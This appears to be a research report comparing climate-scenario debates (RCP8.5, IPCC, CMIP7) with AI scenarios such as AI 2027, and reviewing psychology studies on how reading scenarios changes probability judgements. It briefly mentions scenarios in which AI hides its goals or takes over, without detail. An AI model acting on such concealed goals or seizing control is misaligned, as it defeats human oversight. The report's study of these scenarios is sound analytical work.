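The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios. It described its six scenario groups as "equally sound" and cautioned readers against treating the spread of published scenarios as a probability distribution. Many earlier studies had used the same reference scenario, so their results could be similar only because they shared a starting point. The same caution applies to AI scenarios, since many alternatives to *AI 2027* start from its premises.

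In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that scenarios without likelihoods were of limited use to policy-makers. Grubler and Nakicenovic, two of the IPCC scenario writers, replied in the same journal that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely (*Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, 2001). People on Schneider's side warned that, without expert probabilities, decision-makers would invent their own for political reasons.

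That warning was at least partly right. Schenk and Lensink found that some contributors to the IPCC report had elsewhere described one of the four families as "dynamics as usual", although the report treated all four as equally possible. An outside writer had chosen one of the highest-emissions scenarios as business as usual. Schenk and Lensink thought the scenarios were obviously not equally plausible. Several assumed that income per person would grow by more than 3 percent a year for a century, a rate no economy had sustained for even fifty years.

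Grubler and Nakicenovic's side also had a strong argument. Researchers can estimate how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide by comparing models with past temperatures, but they have no similar way to estimate what people will choose to do. Lempert and colleagues add that the twenty-first century may differ from the twentieth as much as the twentieth did from the nineteenth, so past trends are a poor basis for estimates. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, point out that forecasting is also difficult because people change their behaviour in response to forecasts. They suggest combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which give the chance of a result if a particular scenario comes about.

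### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The next generation of climate scenarios included RCP8.5, published in 2011, in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use increases fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that its designers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, which made it a worst case even among those. But the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them communicated poorly, and many people came to present RCP8.5 as the most likely result of business as usual. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), the "business as usual" label was widespread in both scientific and popular writing.

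Hausfather and colleagues' figures imply about 4.5°C of warming by 2100 under RCP8.5, compared with about 3.5°C for the average scenario without climate policy. Anyone who treated RCP8.5 as the default would overestimate both the expected warming and the effect of later climate policy.

In 2020 Hausfather and Peters asked researchers, again in *Nature*, to stop using the worst case as the most likely outcome. They also wanted the IPCC to attach best-estimate probabilities to emissions scenarios. The replies were mixed:

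- Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, a post on the blog RealClimate, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think this would change much of substance.
- Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, was more hostile. He noted that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather.
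- *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the pathway as a tool for assessing physical risk. Its cumulative emissions were within 1 percent of the historical total, and it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies.
- Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agreed that the IPCC should mark RCP8.5 as unlikely, but rejected a single set of probabilities.

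The match with past emissions is weaker support for RCP8.5 than it looks, because emissions pathways can resemble each other for decades before they separate. The match could justify using RCP8.5 to study the 2040s, but it wouldn't make the scenario a sensible forecast for 2100. Mann's example is more troubling, because telling people that the worst case is unlikely may lead some of them to ignore the danger.

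Lawrence and colleagues reply that planners who use only the likely range of sea-level rise could build the wrong flood defences and have to make expensive changes later. Flood defences take a long time to plan and may have to last more than fifty years, while sea-level rise after 2050 is very uncertain. Lawrence and colleagues recommend taking small steps now that leave several options open, watching for warning signs, and deciding in advance which signs should trigger a change of plan.

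Whether a planner can ignore an extreme scenario also depends on the decision being made. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, gives the example of people who must adapt to climate change but can't influence it, such as port managers. They may reasonably leave out the highest-emissions scenarios if they expect that visible damage would eventually force governments to act. A government deciding whether to cut emissions can't do the same, because it would be using a scenario that assumes strict cuts to conclude that strict cuts are unnecessary.

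The distinction applies well to AI. A school system planning its teacher training can concentrate on intermediate futures, because it has almost no influence over whether anyone builds a dangerous superintelligence and could do little if someone did. A government deciding whether to regulate the most advanced AI needs the catastrophic scenarios, even if it expects regulation to prevent them.

### A count of coverage against probability

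*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) makes nearly the same comparison for climate change that this report makes for AI. It counts how often IPCC reports mention each temperature and compares the counts with the probability of that much warming. The probabilities are estimates for a carbon dioxide concentration of 700 parts per million, which many scenarios exceed by 2100.

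| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | Higher than for any other temperature | Under 3% |
| 3°C or more | About two thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6°C or more | 10% | Under 1% |

More than half of the mentions were of 1.5°C, partly because governments had asked the IPCC for a special report on that target. The search was crude, and many of the higher temperatures it found had nothing to do with future global warming. One mention of 8°C, for example, referred to the ideal temperature for salmon. Jehn and colleagues think such errors are too small to explain the gap, and the errors they checked would mostly make high temperatures look less neglected than they are.

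A reader of the forum version of *Betting on the best case* objected that a search for "RCP8.5" would have given a very different result, because almost all research on climate impacts compares that pathway with a very low one. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, also thinks coverage favours the extreme end. He says this happens because each successive summary drops some context and journalists then choose the most severe results.

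These accounts can be reconciled. Researchers wrote a great deal about the 1.5°C and 2°C targets and also ran many studies of the highest pathway, so warming of around 3°C could get little attention in either body of work. Widely read AI scenarios have a similar gap between utopia and extinction. Jehn and colleagues wanted more research on high temperatures because such warming was likely and because it would do disproportionate harm, so they were not asking for coverage strictly in proportion to probability.

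### The scenarios of 2026

The latest set of scenarios for climate models is a compromise between the two sides. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe seven emissions pathways. They kept the number small because large climate models take a lot of computing time to run. They judge the successor to RCP8.5 implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. A "Medium" pathway extends current policies, while the highest and lowest pathways mark the limits of what they consider plausible.

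Van Vuuren and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, because estimating them would require subjective choices that the research community doesn't share. But they expect the scenarios at the two ends of their range to be less likely than those in between. A critic in the American Enterprise Institute's *The apocalypse machine rolls on* complained that nobody had formally assessed what "plausible" meant for the highest pathway in an earlier draft. The published version defines "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood and acknowledges that the judgement is subjective.

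Hausfather and colleagues assign probabilities at the next step, much as Dessai and Hulme suggested. They use 841 runs of a simple climate model to estimate that the Medium pathway would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 3.7°C and about a 2 percent chance of 4°C or more. Readers can see that a moderate scenario includes a small chance of a severe result without anyone having to estimate how likely the pathway itself is.

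Retiring RCP8.5, the old worst-case climate scenario, was politically damaging. President Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, although RCP8.5 had never been a projection of what would happen. *AI 2027* had a milder version of this problem when newspapers reported that its writers had postponed their prediction.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

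Methods that work in one field may not work in another. Parson (2008) made this point about climate change, which differs in structure from the fields where scenario planning was already well established. AI differs from climate change in at least four ways that matter here.

Climate scenarios can be placed on a shared temperature scale, where 2.8°C lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and anyone can check which pathway actual emissions are following. AI scenarios have no agreed scale that puts an AI-run surveillance state halfway between extinction and utopia, so even classifying their endings takes judgement. Some parts of an AI scenario, such as test scores and company revenues, are easy to check, but they are of little help in predicting how the scenario will end.

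Climate researchers also have physical models that turn an emissions pathway into a range of temperatures. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to ask a panel what would happen if progress were slow or rapid, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2026. The answers are conditional probabilities of the kind Dessai and Hulme wanted, but they come from human judgement about a situation nobody has experienced.

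A more basic difference is that designers of climate scenarios expect middle outcomes to be more likely than extreme ones. People who think AI will lead to either utopia or extinction would regard a "medium" AI scenario as the least realistic. Placing one at the centre of a set would favour one side of this dispute, even though it would look neutral. The forecasts give some support for placing it there, since most groups put more than half of their probability on intermediate outcomes.

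Finally, there may be much less time to correct mistakes about AI than about climate change. Researchers had more than a decade to compare RCP8.5 with real emissions, and most of the damage projected under it lay further ahead. Lawrence and colleagues' advice to wait for warning signs works for a sea wall because the sea rises slowly. If AI went from automating research to superintelligence within a year or two, governments might see the signs too late to act on them. This strengthens the case for studying catastrophic AI scenarios in advance, even for someone who considers them unlikely.

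### What AI scenario writers have tried

The simplest remedy is to state a probability, but most of the famous AI scenarios give none for their endings. A probability for the type of ending would be more informative than one for the whole story, which would help little because any detailed story is extremely unlikely. Beside its race ending, *AI 2027* could have included its own estimate of the chance that humans permanently lose control, by any route and at any date.

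Schenk and Lensink prefer verbal labels to numerical distributions, which they think pull readers' attention towards business as usual. They believe critics would probably not have objected to the most hopeful IPCC scenario if its economic assumptions had been labelled "extremely optimistic". Some AI writers already do something similar. But the market reaction to Citrini Research's scenario suggests that a disclaimer doesn't stop people from reacting to a story, though investors could sensibly react to a risk even if they considered it unlikely.

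A second remedy is to attach forecasting questions to a scenario's milestones. The Foresight Institute did this for AI Pathways, its pair of scenarios about controllable AI tools and decentralised technology. The questions were on Metaculus, with a $5,000 prize fund for the eight best commenters. Prizes for comments can be awarded without waiting many years for the questions to resolve, but they give forecasters no direct reason to be accurate.

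Milestones limit how likely a story can be, because a story is never more probable than its least probable step. If forecasters give three necessary milestones 60, 40 and 20 percent, the story has at most a 20 percent chance. If the milestones were independent, it would have less than 5 percent. Forecasting questions about milestones can also serve as the warning signs that Lawrence and colleagues recommend, but only if they distinguish one ending from another. Both versions of *AI 2027* share every event up to October 2027, so even perfect forecasts of those events would not show which ending was more likely.

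The third remedy is to ask for rival scenarios, as the *AI 2027* team did by offering prizes. The disappointing response suggests an open invitation is not enough, perhaps because a good scenario takes months to write, much longer than a critique. An organisation that commissions a set of scenarios can fill a particular gap, as the Government Office for Science did with Augmented Growth. The clearest gap now is in scenarios of good intermediate futures set after 2030.

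A writer could outline such a story from conditional forecasts, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts for a world with rapid AI progress. The writer would still have to make the forecasts consistent with each other, because medians from separate questions can together describe a world that no single forecaster expects.

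## How does reading a scenario change judgements of probability?

Reading a scenario usually makes its ending seem more likely, and futures the reader has not pictured seem less likely as a result. Psychologists have found this pattern in judgements about elections, floods, illnesses and cars that won't start. The shift is not always an error, because a scenario can remind people of something they had overlooked. Reading several different scenarios weakens the effect but doesn't reliably make people's forecasts more accurate.

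### Imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, conducted before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

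Earlier researchers had asked people to explain a hypothetical event, and thought the event then seemed more likely because the explanation supplied causes for it. Carroll asked some of his students to explain the event as well as imagine it, but their predictions did not differ from those of students who had only imagined it. He concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

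Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of both kinds and offered a different account. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and see how well it fits what they know. While doing this, they think about the problem in terms of that outcome, weigh the evidence differently and look for different information. They end up more confident in that outcome and less confident in reasonable alternatives.

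Koehler's account fits scenarios well. To follow *AI 2027*, readers have to accept, while reading, that AI will soon do most AI research and may be hiding its goals. They do the same for each of its two endings, but not for outcomes it doesn't depict.

Imagining an event can also influence behaviour. In 1982 Gregory and colleagues found that homeowners who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when a company later offered it.

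How easily people can picture an event also seems to affect how likely they think it is. In the experiments behind *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder in which the defendant claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. They gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. People may therefore judge an intermediate AI future less likely than they otherwise would, even before anyone writes a scenario, because "a great deal changes and life goes on" brings no particular picture to mind.

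Someone who becomes more worried after reading an AI scenario may have a good reason. She may have learned that companies are trying to automate their own research, or met an argument she had not considered. Carroll's students, by contrast, learned nothing new about the election, so they had no good reason to change their forecasts. Separating the effect of the story from the effect of new information would require a comparison group that received the same facts and arguments without the story.

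### Adding detail

Adding events to a story can never make it more probable, because each added event might not happen. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) shows that most people break it in some circumstances.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

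Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the mistake easier to avoid. When the plain option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When students had to choose which description to bet ten dollars on, 56 percent made the mistake. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent did. Knowing the subject didn't help much either. When 103 doctors were given similar problems about patients' symptoms, with the single symptom and the combination in the same list, an average of 91 percent rated the combination as more likely.

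Tversky and Kahneman ran the experiments closest to AI scenarios in 1982. They asked 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. Most of the people at the conference were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Half of each group judged an event alone, and the other half judged it together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates.

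| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Event alone | Added cause | Event with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

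The forecasters gave an invasion followed by a diplomatic break more than three times the probability they gave a diplomatic break alone. They should have given the combination a lower probability, since the two countries could also have broken off relations for some other reason.

The added detail doesn't have to be a cause, since Linda's feminism merely fits her description. But when it is a cause, the causal link accounts for much of the error. In another experiment, 58 percent of 115 students thought that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two different men in the survey, only 29 percent made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is if the cause happens, and that this higher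 probability raises their estimate of both happening.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an invasion and a 40 percent chance that an invasion would end diplomatic relations. The chance of both is 0.4 percent, but 40 percent is the figure that comes to mind. Readers of *AI 2027* could easily make the same mistake. An AI takeover looks quite likely from the point where the story splits in two, but the chance that the world both reaches that point and then has a takeover is much lower.

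Critics of the Linda experiment argue that people who see both options together take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 other students to rate each option separately from 1 to 9, which gave them no reason to read it that way, and 82 percent still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. The objection also can't explain the forecasters' answers, because none of them saw both versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* and asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

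The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates can't both be right, but it is less clear which group was wrong. The forecasters who judged the diplomatic break alone may have forgotten about Poland, in which case their 0.14 percent was too low and the scenario corrected an oversight. Or the scenario may have made a remote possibility seem too likely. The fact that no break happened doesn't settle the question, because both groups thought one was very unlikely.

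People are much less likely to rate a combination of events as more probable than one of those events alone when they count cases instead of judging a probability, for example by estimating how many of a hundred men have had a heart attack and how many of those are also over 55. A forecaster could similarly imagine a hundred possible futures and estimate how many contain a given event, and how many of those also follow the rest of the scenario. This is harder with AI because there is no record of past cases to draw on.

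Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was possible and help set limits on its probability. But they warned against using them as the main way to judge probability, partly because a story makes an outcome that results from a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways.

This bias particularly lowers the probability that readers give to intermediate futures. Events could depart at many points from a story that leads to superintelligence and then to an extreme outcome. Each departure may be unlikely, like the shocks that *AI 2027* left out, so no single account of one seems convincing. Together, the departures may be more likely than the story, and many lead to intermediate worlds.

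### Leaving causes off a list

People also fail to notice what a scenario leaves out. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier about cars that won't start. Participants saw a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw it without three of the named branches. The instructions warned both groups that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. Both groups then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

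Anyone who saw the shorter diagram should have counted all the missing causes under "all other problems". The table shows the results when the diagram left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief.

| Cause of failure | Students, full diagram | Students, shorter diagram | Mechanics, full diagram | Mechanics, shorter diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
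| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| The three missing branches | 39% | Not shown | 38% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 8% | 47% | 6% | 44% |

The students who saw the shorter diagram gave "all other problems" 14 percent when they should have given it 47. They moved most of the missing probability to the causes still shown, raising the battery from 26 to 43 percent. Another group saw a diagram without the battery, fuel and engine branches and gave "all other problems" 23 percent instead of 61.

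Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else, but their figures suggest that experience helped more than that. The mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing probability to "all other problems", compared with 16 and 28 percent for the two groups of students. But there were only 29 mechanics, and even they moved less than half of the missing probability.

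In a repeat of the experiment, which gave similar results, people who saw a shorter diagram also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start at all. Leaving out causes therefore lowered the estimated probability of any failure to start, as well as distorting the estimates for each cause.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people might not think of the missing causes, might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or might trust the diagram to include everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that uncertainty about the branches made the problem worse.

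When a story has one catastrophic ending and one happy one, intermediate outcomes are in a similar position to "all other problems". Readers who estimate how likely each ending is must think of the other outcomes themselves, including slow progress, a partial recovery from a disaster, or a rich and badly governed world. If they behave like the students, they will give the two endings most of the probability that belongs to those other outcomes. AI outcomes are also likely to be harder to categorize than car problems, since people disagree about whether a comfortable life under AI rule counts as utopia.

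The experiment compares one group's estimates with another's, not with records of real breakdowns. The people who saw the full diagram may have overestimated the probability of some of its rarer causes because they had just read about them. The figures therefore don't show how much of the distortion comes from the shorter diagram and how much from the full one.

Slovic and colleagues also report a comparison of two American newspapers' coverage of causes of death with people's estimates of how many Americans die from each. Disease killed almost a hundred times as many people as homicide, but the papers published about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease. People tended to give higher estimates for the causes that received more coverage, with a correlation of about 0.7. Slovic and colleagues noted that coverage might shape people's opinions or follow them.

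Later research casts more doubt on the influence of the press. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024), the psychologist Thorsten Pachur has disproved the belief that people misjudge these risks because the media report dramatic deaths so often, a belief that goes back to a single 1978 study. This weakens the argument that readers will think extinction is likely because so many stories depict it. It is less relevant to the experiments above, in which people judged an outcome just after reading or thinking about it.

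### How unpacking works

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a single explanation for many of these results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can seem more or less likely. In their theory, the judged probability of description A rather than description B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

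Here s(A) is the support for A, the strength of the evidence that its description brings to mind. Splitting a broad description into named cases, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually increases its support because people remember cases they had forgotten and pay more attention to those they already had in mind.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors. They told the doctors about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half of the doctors divided 100 percent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors given the short list assigned an average of 50 percent to "none of the above". Those given the long list assigned an average total of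 69 percent to the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities. The average for gastroenteritis was 31 percent with the short list and 16 percent with the long one.

To apply the theory to AI with invented numbers, suppose a person who has read no scenarios assigns support of 2 to extinction, 2 to utopia and 4 to "anything else".

| Situation | Extinction | Utopia | Anything else | Probability of "anything else" |
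|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 / 8 = 50% |
| After vivid stories about extinction and utopia | 3.6 | 3.0 | 4 | 4 / 10.6 = 38% |
| After "anything else" is also unpacked into named cases | 3.6 | 3.0 | 6 | 6 / 12.6 = 48% |

The two stories lower the probability of "anything else" by 12 points without giving any reason to think it less likely. Its support stays at 4 throughout, and its probability falls only because support for the other outcomes rises. Describing some intermediate futures in detail restores most of the lost probability.

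The wording of the question has a similar effect even without a story. If a survey offered only "an extreme outcome" and "anything else", the same person might feel support of 3 for an extreme outcome, less than the combined 4 she felt for extinction and utopia when considering them separately. "Anything else", with support of 4, would then get a probability of 4 / 7, or 57 percent.

This could explain why researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave catastrophe a probability of 14 to 19 percent when asked about it directly, but only 9 percent when it was one of five listed outcomes. Suppose a researcher's support for catastrophe is 1. If she thinks of everything else as one vague alternative with a support of 5, she gives catastrophe a probability of 1 / 6, or 17 percent. If the survey lists four other outcomes with a total support of 10, she gives it 1 / 11, or 9 percent. These support values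 are invented to fit the survey results, and the questions also differed in other ways, but the answers differ in the direction the theory predicts.

The list of five did not necessarily give the better answer, because support theory describes how people judge probabilities, not which judgements are correct. Someone could equally unpack catastrophe into five kinds of AI takeover and leave everything else in one category, and the intermediate share would then fall.

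### Where the theory holds and where it fails

The clearest result from Redelmeier and colleagues came from a question about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Fifty-two experienced doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes that together covered every possibility.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
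| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Each doctor gave too much weight to the outcome they were shown, relative to the three they were not shown. If separate groups each read a different AI scenario and estimated the probability of its ending, they could make the same mistake, and their estimates could easily add up to well over 100 percent.

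Asking people about an outcome is not enough to make them exaggerate its probability. Redelmeier and colleagues told 149 medical students about the same patient and asked half of them how likely he was to survive his stay in hospital and the other half how likely he was to die. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99. Totals exceed 100 percent only when the alternatives include several possibilities that people have to think of for themselves.

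Unpacking can also change decisions. In a fourth experiment, 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever, a headache and lupus, a disease of the immune system. For half of the students, the description ended by mentioning sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses. For the rest, it also mentioned four more serious conditions. Twenty percent of those who read the short version would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32 percent of those who read the long one. A policy-maker who reads about several ways AI could go wrong may likewise ask for precautions that she would not have considered after reading about one.

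A similar effect appeared outside medicine in a later experiment. Thirty-two men who had planned searches for missing people judged whether someone was still inside the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left thought it more likely that the person was outside the area.

The formula has not held up in every test. It implies that the probabilities people give to two complementary outcomes add up to 100 percent, as they almost did for the medical students. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below 100, and revised the formula to allow for people treating the outcome they are asked about differently from its alternative.

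Unpacking doesn't always raise a probability either. In 2004 Sloman and colleagues found that naming unusual examples of a category could lower its judged probability, apparently because people concentrate on the examples, which have little evidence behind them. Someone who wants readers to take intermediate AI futures seriously should therefore start with the most likely ones, such as slow productivity gains along with large job losses in some professions. Opening with the birth rate of 0.1 from *A Medium Scenario* might make the whole category seem far-fetched.

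### Experts who took every scenario seriously

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested unpacking on political experts as part of the almost 20-year project behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to the economist Jason Collins's summary of the book, Tetlock usually gave experts three possible outcomes and had them divide ten points among them. One question was whether a government would lose power, keep it or strengthen its position at the next election.

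In a separate set of exercises, experts gave probabilities for possible futures of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. They then worked through scenarios that led to different outcomes and gave probabilities again. They now rated most of the outcomes as more likely, including some that could not happen together, and the probabilities added up to more than one.

Scenarios most affected the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are comfortable with exceptions. Foxes were normally better forecasters than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. But foxes could see how almost any scenario might happen, so they gave too much probability to too many of them. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their view of the world.

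Tetlock's result suggests that reading more scenarios may not correct the effect of one-sided ones. Suppose someone reads three equally persuasive AI stories and gives extinction 40 percent, utopia 40 percent and an intermediate outcome 60 percent. The total is 140 percent, so at least one of the figures is too high. If she divides each by 1.4, she gets about 29, 29 and 43 percent. Her answers are then consistent, but this method assumes that the stories inflated all three in the same proportion, which is unlikely if one was much more vivid than the others.

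Most surveys require answers that add up to 100 percent, which prevents respondents from giving high probabilities to several incompatible outcomes. Separate questions about extinction, mass unemployment and an end to most diseases have no such requirement. People who have recently read about all three may give each a high probability without noticing that some combinations are impossible.

### Does it help to read several scenarios?

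Thinking about alternatives weakens the effect of imagining one outcome. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked some people to explain one hypothetical outcome and others to explain two. People who explained two were less biased towards the outcome they had explained first, provided the alternative was plausible, even if it was not the opposite of the first. If the result carries over to AI, a believable story about an ordinary future, and not only one about utopia, should weaken the effect of a story about extinction. It might also lead readers to think of other possibilities on their own.

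Reading several scenarios can also make people less certain. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that people who had read differing scenarios gave wider ranges for their forecasts. This is an improvement if their ranges would otherwise have been too narrow, and Slovic and colleagues report that people's ranges usually are. When researchers asked for ranges that should have contained the true value 98 percent of the time, the ranges missed it 20 to 50 percent of the time.

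A wider range does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate. Schnaars and Topol (1987) found that multiple scenarios did not improve sales forecasts. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could worsen both their demand forecasts and their production decisions. *AI 2027* also gives readers an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, but those studies concerned near-term sales, and participants had past figures to work from. A story can distract a forecaster from good data. Forecasters have much less data about superintelligence, so a scenario may do less harm there and could do some good.

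Training in how to use scenarios may be more useful than reading them, although another kind of training has worked better. In a large forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run in the 2010s, some participants learned to develop scenarios and others learned to reason about probabilities. *Better forecasting*, also by Collins, reports that the training took less than an hour a year. The scenario course taught people to think of new futures, question their assumptions, consider best and worst cases and check that their probabilities added up to 100 percent. The probability course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. In the first year, participants who took the probability course forecast more accurately than those who took the scenario course.

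Most of that advice is hard to follow for the long-run effects of AI, because nobody agrees on which past events are similar. Redelmeier and colleagues give doctors advice that doesn't depend on similar past events. They recommend unpacking broad categories and comparing possibilities described at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with everything else. For AI, that would mean giving people equally detailed descriptions of extinction, utopia, and good, mixed and bad intermediate futures, then asking them to divide 100 percent among the five.

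## What is known about readers of AI scenarios in particular?

Very little is known. No published experiment seems to have compared readers of an AI scenario with an extreme ending with readers of one with an intermediate ending. Researchers have tested related material, such as arguments about extinction, news headlines and predicted dates for mass automation. Most of it changed people's views only slightly, and none of these studies checked whether the change lasted. Nearly all measured worry, agreement or the probability people gave to a single outcome, so they can't show how the material affected the probability people gave to intermediate outcomes.

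### The closest experiment

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading a short passage. Each expert read one of four passages, assigned at random: an excerpt from the famous AI scenario *Situational Awareness*, a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy that is mainly about other dangerous technologies, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither extinction nor AGI.

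The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effects. One reader dismissed a passage as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predictions that simply extended a trend.

This result is weak evidence that scenarios have no effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, simply comparing the answers afterwards would reliably detect only a difference of about one point on the five-point scale. Field also compared a scenario with arguments and a news article, but not with a scenario that had a different ending.

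Other researchers have compared two extremes with nothing in between. In *Behavioral science of voting in hypothetical utopia and dystopia scenarios*, 1,109 people in Finland imagined their country five years ahead, once as a utopia and once as a dystopia. AI was a minor detail. In the utopia, it had taken over most routine work, and people worked six and a half hours a day. This is a pleasant version of ordinary life, so even the "utopia" is intermediate under the code used for scenario endings.

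Two trials may produce relevant results. Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered a randomised trial about beliefs in technological progress, due to end in September 2026, but is keeping the design secret so that participants can't learn it. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* is a plan for another trial, with 1,500 people.

### Imagining a future without expecting it

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024–25. None was studying science or engineering. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student thought would actually happen.

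The students described dystopias easily, often by naming a film. One student at first answered only, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being prompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Some knew the plots only from jokes and conversation. One said *Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it.

Students found positive futures harder to imagine. Most offered a few general hopes, such as better healthcare, or described robots that cook and clean. Even when allowed to imagine anything, many described something close to the present with less housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this an imagination gap and attribute it to a shortage of positive stories to draw on.

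However, the students generally thought the films' worst futures, which they could picture most vividly, were unlikely or 100 to 200 years away. They found modest improvements more believable. This complicates the idea that whatever comes to mind easily seems likely.

The films did influence expectations indirectly. Most students thought science fiction exaggerated real problems, so they expected milder versions of those problems. Only six called it entirely unrealistic, and only two highly realistic. A reader of *AI 2027* reacted similarly, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog that not everything would happen so fast but that "even 10% of it would be enough to redraw the map".

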